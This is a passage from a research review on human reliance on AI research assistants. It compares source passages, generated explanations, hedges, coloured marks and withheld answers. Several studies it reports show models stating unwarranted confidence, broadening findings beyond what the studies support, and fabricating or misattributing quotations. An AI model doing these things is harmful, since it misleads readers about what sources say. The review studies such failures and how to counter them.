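How much scientists gain from checking sources probably depends on the topic. Within their specialty, they should catch more wrong answers unaided, which leaves less for a source display to improve. Outside it, they are more like the people answering Theta's questions. A familiar journal or author's name might even make a citation more persuasive to a scientist than to someone who has never heard of either.

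The experiments also differ in setting from scientists' use of research assistants. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that controlled experiments establish the effects of particular cues, while people in real conversations see many cues at once. A scientist reading a long report sees citations, hedges, headings and familiar names together, and makes many small decisions about what to keep.

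In an experiment with researchers, Martin-Boyle and colleagues found a different pattern from Ding and colleagues. When participants saw a detailed display of claims and evidence, their trust fell by a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.44), with no detectable change in reliance.

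## Experiments on checking extracted facts with passages or generated explanations

Most people in the online experiments never opened a source, so we can learn little from those results about which kind of evidence helps people who read it. Irons and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested this with 162 members of the public. Participants checked facts that a model had extracted from articles. They worked from the full article, three passages from it, or an explanation written by a model.

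The three articles came from the news site *The Conversation* and covered research on threatened animals. For each article, the small open model GPT-OSS:20B filled in five fields: the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants marked each of the 15 answers correct or incorrect. About 30% of the answers they saw were plausible falsehoods that the researchers had planted.

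The passages were the three paragraphs that best matched the answer and the name of its field according to BM25, the measure of shared words that Asta also uses. GPT-OSS:20B wrote the explanations, justifying the answer after reading the whole article. People who got passages or explanations could not open the article itself.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
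| Average time per correct decision | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own decision (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that extracted the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

Both aids saved time, and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). People who saw explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% of the answers were right. A designer who considered only time and accuracy might well choose explanations and miss this problem.

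### The errors behind the averages

The published averages are enough to work out roughly how many wrong answers each group caught. With 70% of answers right and 30% wrong:

**Accuracy = 0.7 × share of right answers accepted + 0.3 × share of wrong answers rejected**

**Acceptance = 0.7 × share of right answers accepted + 0.3 × (1 − share of wrong answers rejected)**

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the right answers and leaves:

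**Share of wrong answers rejected = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6**

For the explanation group, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 41%. Adding the two equations gives the share of right answers accepted, (accuracy + acceptance − 0.3) ÷ 1.4.

| Calculated from the published means | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
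| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected, per 100 answers | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Share of accepted answers that were wrong | 11% | 9% | 21% |

These figures assume that exactly 30% of the analysed answers were wrong. If the true share was 27% or 33%, the explanation group caught 39–41% of the errors and the passage group caught 78–84%. Irons and colleagues also compared the groups on wrong answers alone and found that the explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups. They don't report a test comparing the passage and full-article groups, so the 7-point gap between those two may be due to chance.

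The groups had similar accuracy but made very different mistakes. A dataset built from the accepted answers would have about one wrong entry in five with explanations, compared with one in eleven with passages. But people rejected about 11 right answers in every 100 they checked with passages, nearly twice as many as with the full article. These rejections do little harm if they only lead a scientist to open the paper, but more if the entry is dropped from a systematic review.

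People with explanations caught about half as many errors as people with passages but were just as confident in their decisions. They also trusted the extracting AI more, although it gave everyone the same answers. Of the three aids, explanations produced the highest trust score and the worst error detection, so choosing an aid by trust score would have misled a designer.

The best choice also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If the calculated rates stayed the same, explanations would lead to more correct decisions than passages whenever the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, passages would lead people to reject about 13 more right answers and accept only two fewer wrong ones for every 100 answers. Passages would then be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

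### Help with finding and help with deciding

Irons and colleagues explain their results with a distinction from automation research between software that helps people find information and software that helps them decide what to conclude from it. Passages only help readers find information, so readers still have to compare them with the answer. An explanation also recommends a conclusion, which may lead readers to disengage and miss the context they need to spot an error.

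The experiment is not a clean test of this idea because the explanations were one-sided. The researchers prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was false. But participants had read that "a different AI will check the answer" and explain whether it was correct. The same model had actually extracted the real answers, written the false ones and produced the explanations.

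The model sometimes argued against a false answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations, which may account for some of the errors that people caught. A model asked neutrally whether the article supports the answer might help people much more, so the 41% detection rate may not be typical of generated explanations.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, provide better evidence for the distinction because they varied what people saw from a single assistant. Their fact-checking model at Google DeepMind searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. In ten experiments, participants saw different combinations of these outputs and rated the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models.

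The researchers focused on the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant was right on 60.5% of these, while the majority vote of people working without it was right on 71.3%. Showing only the search results and quotations helped people when the assistant was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Versions that included verdicts and confidence scores led people to rely on it too much.

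The most accurate arrangement used the assistant's verdict when the assistant was confident, and otherwise had people decide with the help of search results and quotations. It reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. But as people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that steered them toward a conclusion made them less accurate. A scientist who checks extracted data every week may be more like these practised raters than like a beginner.

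Another option is to show several possible answers without choosing between them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's top two answers to 122 questions on which its confidence was low. The only clear benefit was on questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Their accuracy also rose by 5.3 points on questions the model had answered incorrectly, but this could be due to chance.

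Explanations may also draw readers away from the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on factual claims, and they could click to see two source documents. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, but used them less when the AI also gave a written explanation.

In early trials of that study, people had unlimited time to decide whether a claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore added a five-minute limit and instead asked people whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. People can evidently work from sources when there are only two and they have plenty of time, but scientists checking a long literature summary usually have more sources and less time.

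### Short facts and longer summaries

In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues separated simple answers (the location and the technology) from synthesised ones (the threats, main finding and recommendations), which were lists or summaries. Accuracy on simple answers did not differ measurably between the groups. On synthesised answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

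The false answers show why summaries are harder to check. The capercaillie study found that feeding predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The false summary gave the correct species, method and direction of the effect but reported a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings, so a reader had to check the numbers and what they measured.

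The false recommendations were even harder to check. They correctly included feeding stations across estates in the Cairngorms, a Scottish mountain range, but added hunting restrictions and a public education campaign. To reject that answer with certainty, a reader would need to know that the article doesn't recommend these additions anywhere, which can't be determined from three paragraphs.

People with passages accepted fewer synthesised answers than people with the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that readers may have preferred to reject an answer when the passages were not enough to verify it. The BM25 search could have made this worse, because it can miss a paragraph that supports the answer in different words. A search that also compares meaning, like Asta's, might lead readers to reject fewer correct answers.

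Most of what a research assistant writes is closer to the synthesised answers, and it often draws on several papers at once. Passages will probably help less with checking this kind of writing than they did with checking a study's location.

*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a working tool that already combines the two aids. It shows the three best-matching paragraphs with the shared words in bold, along with the source paper's figures and tables, and writes an explanation if the user asks for one. This seems a sensible design, but the CSIRO experiment gave each person only one aid, so it can't show whether the combination works better.

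### When the explanation is wrong

An earlier experiment tested passages and explanations together. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge whether 20 claims each were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, and half of the claims each worker saw were true. GPT-3.5 generated the explanations after reading the same ten Wikipedia passages that some of the workers saw. Its verdicts were correct for 78% of the claims.

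| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

*The rows are sorted by GPT-3.5's single verdict, even for people who did not see it.*

Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) and explanations (74%), but people took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and 1.0 with explanations. As in the CSIRO study, over-reliance differed greatly despite the similar averages. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation were less accurate than if they had guessed at random.

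People who saw both the passages and the explanation took as long as people who saw only the passages, and were not significantly more accurate. On claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, people with both were 43% accurate, compared with 54% for people with only the passages. This gap is uncertain because each group had only 16 people, but it suggests that a wrong verdict can mislead readers even when they have the source text. Kim and colleagues also found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

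Giving people explanations for and against each claim reduced over-reliance but lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% on claims where the single verdict was right. Participants often chose whichever side sounded more convincing, and GPT-3.5 could write a convincing case for a false claim.

The passages helped much less here than in the CSIRO study. They raised accuracy on the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong only from 49% to 54%, whereas CSIRO's participants caught about 81% of the wrong answers with passages. The origin of the errors probably explains part of the difference. GPT-3.5 made its own mistakes, and it made more of them when the search had missed some of the necessary evidence. It was right 67.6% of the time in those cases, compared with 80.4% when the passages contained all the evidence. Incomplete passages also gave human readers less information for checking the claims.

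CSIRO's planted errors, by contrast, generally conflicted with clear statements in the articles. If a research assistant errs most often on questions where its search has failed, passages would help readers least on those questions, and the 81% detection rate would be too optimistic.

The two experiments do roughly agree on how accurate a model must be for explanations to produce more correct decisions than passages. The threshold is about 70% in Si and colleagues' results and 74% when calculated from the CSIRO results. Many current models, including GPT-OSS:20B in the CSIRO study, exceed that accuracy on simple extraction. The objection to explanations is therefore strongest where a single accepted error has serious consequences, as it can in a meta-analysis.

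### Why another experiment favoured explanations

Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fact or Fiction*, seem to have found the opposite. In their online experiment with 97 people, participants detected false information from a RAG system more accurately with a "factual" or "analogical" explanation than with none. Both kinds of explanation also took more time and mental effort.

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in what researchers call an explanation. A later paper from the same group, *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work* (2026), uses "factual" for references and source paragraphs and "analogical" for similar cases retrieved from a database. If the experiment used the terms the same way, its factual explanations were closer to CSIRO's passages than to CSIRO's explanations. Its factual and analogical explanations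 would both have helped people find evidence without giving them a conclusion.

The comparison groups also differed. Reinhard and colleagues compared explanations with no help, while Irons and colleagues compared them with the full article. An explanation can be better than no help and still be worse than the full article. This also explains the opposite effects on time, since reading an explanation takes less time than reading an article but more time than having nothing to read.

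An explanation that gives a verdict can make people more accurate overall than they are with no help, but worse at catching errors. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, explanations raised overall accuracy from 59% to 74%, but lowered it from 49% to 35% on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong.

None of these experiments tested scientists checking papers in their own field. Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators, who care more about the quality of a dataset and know how source texts are organised, may be less likely to accept a generated explanation. That seems plausible for a familiar kind of study, but experts can't tell from their expertise alone whether an unfamiliar paper reported a rise of 35% or 130%.

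## Experiments on how the answer is worded

Passages and explanations help only the readers who look at them, but everyone who reads an answer sees how it is worded. An assistant can hedge a statement, attach a percentage to it, show a doubtful number in colour or decline to answer. It can also limit a finding to the people and conditions studied.

### One finding, four wordings

In one clinical trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, use this trial to show how a summary can go beyond its source. An assistant could report it in at least four ways:

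| Wording | Example | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | "Dulaglutide improves blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes." | The conclusion, but not how certain it is or how far it applies |
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but it seems that dulaglutide improves blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes." | That something may be wrong, but not what |
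| Numerical confidence | "I am 80% confident that dulaglutide improves blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes." | How likely the statement is to be right, if the number is accurate |
| Limited claim | "In a 26-week trial, young people with type 2 diabetes who took 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide a week had better blood sugar control than those on a placebo. Their body mass index did not change." | Who took what, for how long and with what result |

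The 80% could be the chance that the assistant has reported the trial correctly, that a second trial would find the same thing, or that the drug would help a particular patient. These chances may be very different, and the hedge is ambiguous in the same way.

Readers can check the limited claim against the paper detail by detail. However, the claim includes no estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and the assistant may still have copied the wrong dose. Scope and confidence are separate, so an assistant could state the limited claim and hedge only the detail it is unsure of.

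### Hedges that sent people to check

An online experiment in September 2023 tested how hedging in AI answers affects people's reliance on them. The participants, 404 US crowd workers, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group saw no AI answers. The other three saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four of which were wrong. One of these groups saw the answers without hedges, and the other two saw hedges on half of them, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's unclear, but it seems like").

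| Group | Final answer agreed with the AI | Final answer correct | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

*The figures are estimates from a statistical model. The first column for the no-AI group shows how often people reached the AI's answer on their own.*

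Answers with first-person hedges produced significantly different results from plain answers on all three measures, while impersonal hedges made no significant difference on any of them. People became less willing to use the system even though their decisions improved. People without the AI did best, though mainly because this AI was wrong half the time.

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Hedging seems to have helped by prompting people to search the web, where they could find out which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people said they had done their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

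In an exploratory analysis, hedging raised people's accuracy in the first-person group from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. Impersonal hedges had larger effects, raising accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong and lowering it from 94.8% to 83.1% when it was right. If these rates held for a more accurate assistant, random first-person hedges would lower people's overall accuracy once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 57%.

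Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance based on this experiment, recommends phrases such as "I am not entirely certain that". It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with their own users.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers worded with different stock phrases. The share was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would be only four responses. People clearly relied more on answers with strong wording than on those with weak wording, but these data aren't enough to rank phrases that are nearly synonymous.

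### What readers infer from tone and length

Readers usually can't see how confident a model is, so they have to infer it from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024) measured how well people do this. In a first set of experiments, 122 people read answers with ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For short answers, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

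They used two measures. Calibration error sorts answers into bands by stated confidence and compares each band's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

**Calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the band × |average confidence − share right|)**

The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A reader can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, if a model is right 55% of the time, a reader who gives every answer a 55% chance of being right has a calibration error of zero but an AUC of 0.5.

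| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal numbers helped show which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of this information to readers. Readers also overestimated how accurate the answers were.

In a second set of experiments, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied both the tone and the length of the answers. Readers were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure" and most confident in those that began "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their confidence. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had about nine words and gave no reasoning. Yet readers were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long versions (AUC 0.54) than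 with the shortest (0.57). This is a worry for AI research assistants, whose reports are far longer, though nobody has shown that readers' confidence keeps rising at that length.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if the tone matched the model's confidence. Using the data they already had, they kept only the cases in which the tone a reader happened to see matched the model's confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

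However, readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most readers had little specialist knowledge, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the reader has no way to find a better one, but a research assistant's sources could provide a way.

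### Hedges that don't track errors

Models' wording often doesn't reflect how likely they are to be right. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models tend to favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. In one of the studies it describes, models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Training may be part of the cause. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that people prefer more certain responses, so training a model on people's preferences can teach it to sound sure.

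Asking a model to state its confidence as a number may make it more overconfident. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it gave a numerical score, because it tended to give the top score of 5 regardless. A percentage the model writes is therefore very different from one that software calculates from the model's internal probabilities, although the two would look the same on screen.

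According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models assign higher chances to probability words than people do. If a model also uses these words the way it interprets them, readers will underestimate the chance it means by "likely".

It matters which answers an assistant hedges. In an invented example, an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Readers accept 90% of its plain answers and 50% of its hedged ones, whether or not the answers are right.

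| Answers hedged | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Correct decisions | Correct decisions if readers check hedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 8 | 74 | 74 |
| 25 at random | 16 | 16 | 68 | 78 |
| 25, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones | 12 | 12 | 76 | 86 |
| All 100 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 90 |

*The last column assumes that a check leads to the correct decision 90% of the time.*

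If hedges only make readers more reluctant to rely on answers, then hedging at random leads to fewer correct decisions, and hedging every answer leads to far fewer. In that case hedges, like citations, help only if they track errors.

If readers respond to a hedge by checking the statement, even random hedges can help, as they did in the medical experiment. Hedges that track errors give eight more correct decisions than random ones for the same 25 checks. Uniform hedging does best in the last column only because readers make 100 checks, and few people would check every statement in a literature report. A uniform hedge would not help someone with time for 25 checks decide which statements to check.

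Readers might also learn to ignore a hedge that appears on every answer, much as operators come to disregard an alarm that is usually false. They would then accept answers as readily as if there were no hedge. A standing disclaimer that AI can make mistakes has the same weakness, because it applies equally to every answer.

### Hedges beside matching and unrelated citations

*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a 2025 pilot study that tested hedges and citations together. Six adults answered obscure quiz questions with help from a custom version of ChatGPT. Half of its answers began with "I'm not sure". Every answer came with a citation, but only half of the citations supported the answer. The rest were working links to unrelated pages. Participants could click a button to view the source but could not search elsewhere. They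 then adopted or rejected each answer.

Participants checked the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. After checking, they adopted 58% of the answers with matching citations and 16% of those with unrelated ones. The effect of hedging on adoption overall was much smaller:

| Share of answers adopted | Matching citation | Unrelated citation |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 63.3% | 60.0% |
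| Hedge | 56.7% | 50.0% |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that hedging reduced adoption of answers with unrelated citations but had little effect on those with matching citations. But with 60 answers in each cell, hedging lowered adoption by six answers for unrelated citations and four for matching ones. A difference of two answers among six people is no basis for that conclusion, and the researchers report no significance tests. The increase in checking is much larger and fits what people said in the medical experiment, so it is more believable.

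The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Participants adopted 66 of the 120 answers with unrelated citations. They checked 64 of the 120 and adopted about 10 of those, which implies that they adopted practically all of the 56 they didn't check. By the same calculation, they adopted about 62% of unchecked answers with matching citations. The content of a source shouldn't have such a large effect on people who haven't opened it. Averaging across participants may explain part of the gap, but probably not all.

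The study also can't show whether reliance improved. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and the researchers seem to have balanced right and wrong answers across all four cells. If so, a matching citation was no more likely to accompany a right answer than a wrong one. It was sensible for participants to reject answers that the citations didn't support, but doing so would not have helped them reject wrong answers. The researchers don't report adoption separately for right and wrong answers.

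### Coloured marks

Unlike a hedge on the whole answer, coloured highlighting can show which part is doubtful. One experiment on AI search tested such highlighting with 120 US crowd workers, who had to choose one car from each pair based on the ratio of cargo space to length. One group saw plain answers from GPT-3. Another saw red highlighting on measurements the model had given a probability of 50% or less, and a third saw the same red highlighting plus green on the other measurements.

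In the last of three tasks, the first answer often contained a wrong measurement. On that task, 26% of people with plain answers chose the correct car, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlighting and 58% of those who saw both colours. On the two easier tasks, the groups were about equally accurate. Ratings of the tool's reliability did not differ significantly (4.1, 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5), so there was little sign that the highlighting changed how much people trusted the tool.

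Most of the gain came from follow-up questions. Of the 31 people with highlighting who began the last task by asking for the whole comparison at once, 15 asked a useful follow-up question. Of the 19 such people with plain answers, only 2 asked one in either of the last two tasks.

The experiment's setup made the marks more likely to help. The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the last task, so a second query would usually correct the error, but a research assistant that has misread a paper may well misread it again. The experiment also used an old model because OpenAI's newer models did not reveal their token probabilities at the time.

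A later experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), compared uncertainty marks on individual words, on relations between parts of an answer, and on the answer as a whole. Marks on words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors, perhaps because readers took the unmarked words as confirmed. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. The much larger screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues compared displays, including confidence marks, and found that the choice of display had almost no effect on trust.

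Marks can also be based on how well the answer matches its sources, rather than on the model's confidence. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (*Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, 2026) tested this with 26 creative professionals who develop stories about climate change. Their assistant quoted from 162 research documents. In one version, software searched for each quotation in its cited document and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match and red for a weak match. Clicking on a quotation opened the document at that point. The other version had only numbered citations that opened the document.

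Average trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7 with the coloured version, and hovers over citations rose from 3.5 to 21.4 per person. But 95% of those hovers were on the new underlines, which the plain version didn't have, and hovers on the numbered citations fell to about 1.2 per person. People opened an average of 2.6 sources instead of 1.8, an increase that could easily be due to chance, although looks of under 30 seconds became significantly more common. The coloured version can therefore be said to increase checking only if hovering counts as checking.

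Xu and colleagues reviewed all 84 quotations marked yellow or red and found that 79 were faulty, including 37 that were fabricated and 36 attributed to the wrong source. Participants hovered more often over each yellow or red quotation than over each green one, but the researchers didn't measure whether anyone caught the errors.

About 94% of the quotations were green, so the rise in trust may have been justified. But a green line means only that the quoted words appear in the document. It doesn't show that they support the sentence around them or that the document is right. One participant described some of the answers about hydrogen as factually wrong.

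### Withholding the answer

An assistant can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami (2025) describe such a system for photonics, the technology of light, in *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval*. It splits a hard question into subtopics, rates its confidence in each as low, medium or high, and searches for more material on any subtopic not rated high. After five failed attempts, it tells the user that it could not reach high confidence. In a blind comparison, experts preferred its answers to those of two simpler systems, but they were judging the answers' quality, not deciding whether to rely on them.

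When an assistant withholds an answer, the reader can't decide whether to rely on it. If 80 of 100 answers are right and the assistant withholds 20, of which 12 are wrong, the share of right answers among those shown rises from 80% to 90%, but the reader loses eight right answers. Hedging the 20 answers instead would let the reader check and use them rather than start again.

Users may also resent refusals. The assistant that Xu and colleagues tested replied that it had "not enough information" when its documents didn't cover a question. One participant called these replies "hard stops" and expected a partial answer. No experiment seems to have compared withheld answers with hedged ones to see which leads to better decisions.

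### Claims broader than the study

All these marks and hedges concern whether a statement is right, but a summary can also mislead by dropping the limits of a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee tested how often this happens by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
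- reported a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the sample
- recommended an action

Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts usually contained more:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
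| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely in every model tested that way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and roughly doubled their odds across the study. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%, so temperature may affect how broad the claims are as well as how much they vary. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, although the difference was close to significant for Claude 3.7 (p = 0.064).

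The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize 100 full medical articles, and compared the results with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

These figures measure changes in wording, which may not be errors. Changing "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase" counts as a generalization, though many scientists would write the second version themselves. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader claims were justified or test whether they misled readers. They collected their newest summaries in March 2025, so none of the ten models is current. No similar test of newer models seems to have appeared.

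The dulaglutide example is more serious than a change of tense. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes, but left out the dose, the 26-week timeframe and the comparison with a placebo. A reader who opened the citation would find a real trial with a positive result and might well accept the broader claim.

The overbroad claims often contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may", but a hedge doesn't restore the missing limits. In another case, LLaMA 3.3 wrote that a study "suggests" that the drug enoxaparin prevents blood clots better than aspirin after a hip or knee replacement. The original finding covered only patients with osteoarthritis in the first 90 days. "Suggests" might make a reader more cautious about the whole claim, but a surgeon whose patient needs a new hip after a fracture would still not learn that the study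 had excluded such patients.

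## Experiments with scientists and physicians

Most of the experiments on displays and wording tested members of the public, who often knew little about the subject and had little at stake. Three others gave detailed source displays to people with research or medical training and recorded what they did. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the PaperTrail interface on NASA researchers, and Chanda and colleagues tested the CORA assistant on physicians. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested a way of opening citations step by step, mostly on graduate students.

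| | PaperTrail | CORA | Attribution gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 26 NASA scientists and engineers | 46 physicians who treat skin conditions | 20 people, nearly all graduate students |
| Task | Edit two AI-written drafts | Answer 16 exam questions, then keep or change each answer | Correct and expand a paragraph from each of two AI answers |
| Compared with | A simpler display of source passages | The physician's own unaided answer | Ordinary citations plus two commercial reading tools |
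| Known right answers | No | Yes | No, but experts graded the results |
| Trust questionnaire | Yes | No | No |

### How PaperTrail compares an answer with its sources

An ordinary citation doesn't show which part of a sentence it supports or what the answer has left out. PaperTrail is designed to show both by comparing claims from the papers with claims from the answer.

The system lists the papers' claims in advance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads each paragraph and writes its claims as short, checkable statements that make sense on their own. Software then finds sentences in the paper that resemble each claim and stores them as evidence. When a user asks a question, Gemini writes an answer from the full papers, and a second request to the model splits that answer into claims. The system selects the paper claims relevant to the question, and the model pairs them with answer claims that mean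 the same thing.

Paper claims with a match in the answer appear on teal cards under the heading "Claims included in answer", and those without a match appear on red cards under "Claims omitted from answer". A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers. The system also flags evidence in the answer as possibly unsupported if it differs too much from the evidence in the papers.

In the dengue example, PaperTrail could show a red card if an answer recommended weekly trapping but didn't mention the trial in which weekly trapping missed early outbreaks. Few other displays reveal omissions, though PaperTrail can check only the papers it has.

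The marks can also be wrong. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the extraction on 50 biomedical abstracts in which people had marked the claims, and it found 88% of them. On a second set, where an older language model had written the reference claims, it found 62%. If the extraction misses a claim in the papers, a correct statement in the answer may look unsupported, and users can't easily tell this from a real error. Some red cards also don't indicate a fault, because a short answer has to leave out most of what four papers contain.

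### Lower trust, similar editing

The NASA researchers edited two drafts of about 300 words that Gemini had written about four papers on Mars missions. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against criticism. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, a simpler interface where clicking on a sentence brought up the source text behind it. Both interfaces showed source passages, so the experiment tested what PaperTrail's breakdown into claims added.

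| Average | Simpler interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance, from edit distance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 |
| Clicks on source features | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Only the falls in trust and usability were statistically significant. In a draft with 150 counted words, the two reliance scores would correspond to about 40 and 38 changed words. But with 26 people, the study could have missed a modest change in reliance. If each person's two reliance scores had a correlation of about 0.5, the data would be compatible with a change between a fall of about 0.08 and a rise of about 0.12.

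Trust fell without a change in behaviour, but the fall wasn't necessarily an improvement. The same model wrote the answers in both interfaces, and nobody counted the errors in the drafts, so the experiment can't show whether people had trusted the model too much with the simpler interface.

The unchanged reliance score is just as hard to interpret, because edit distance doesn't show whether people fixed errors. People edited about as much with PaperTrail as without it, but they could still have caught more errors with it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess the quality of the edited texts.

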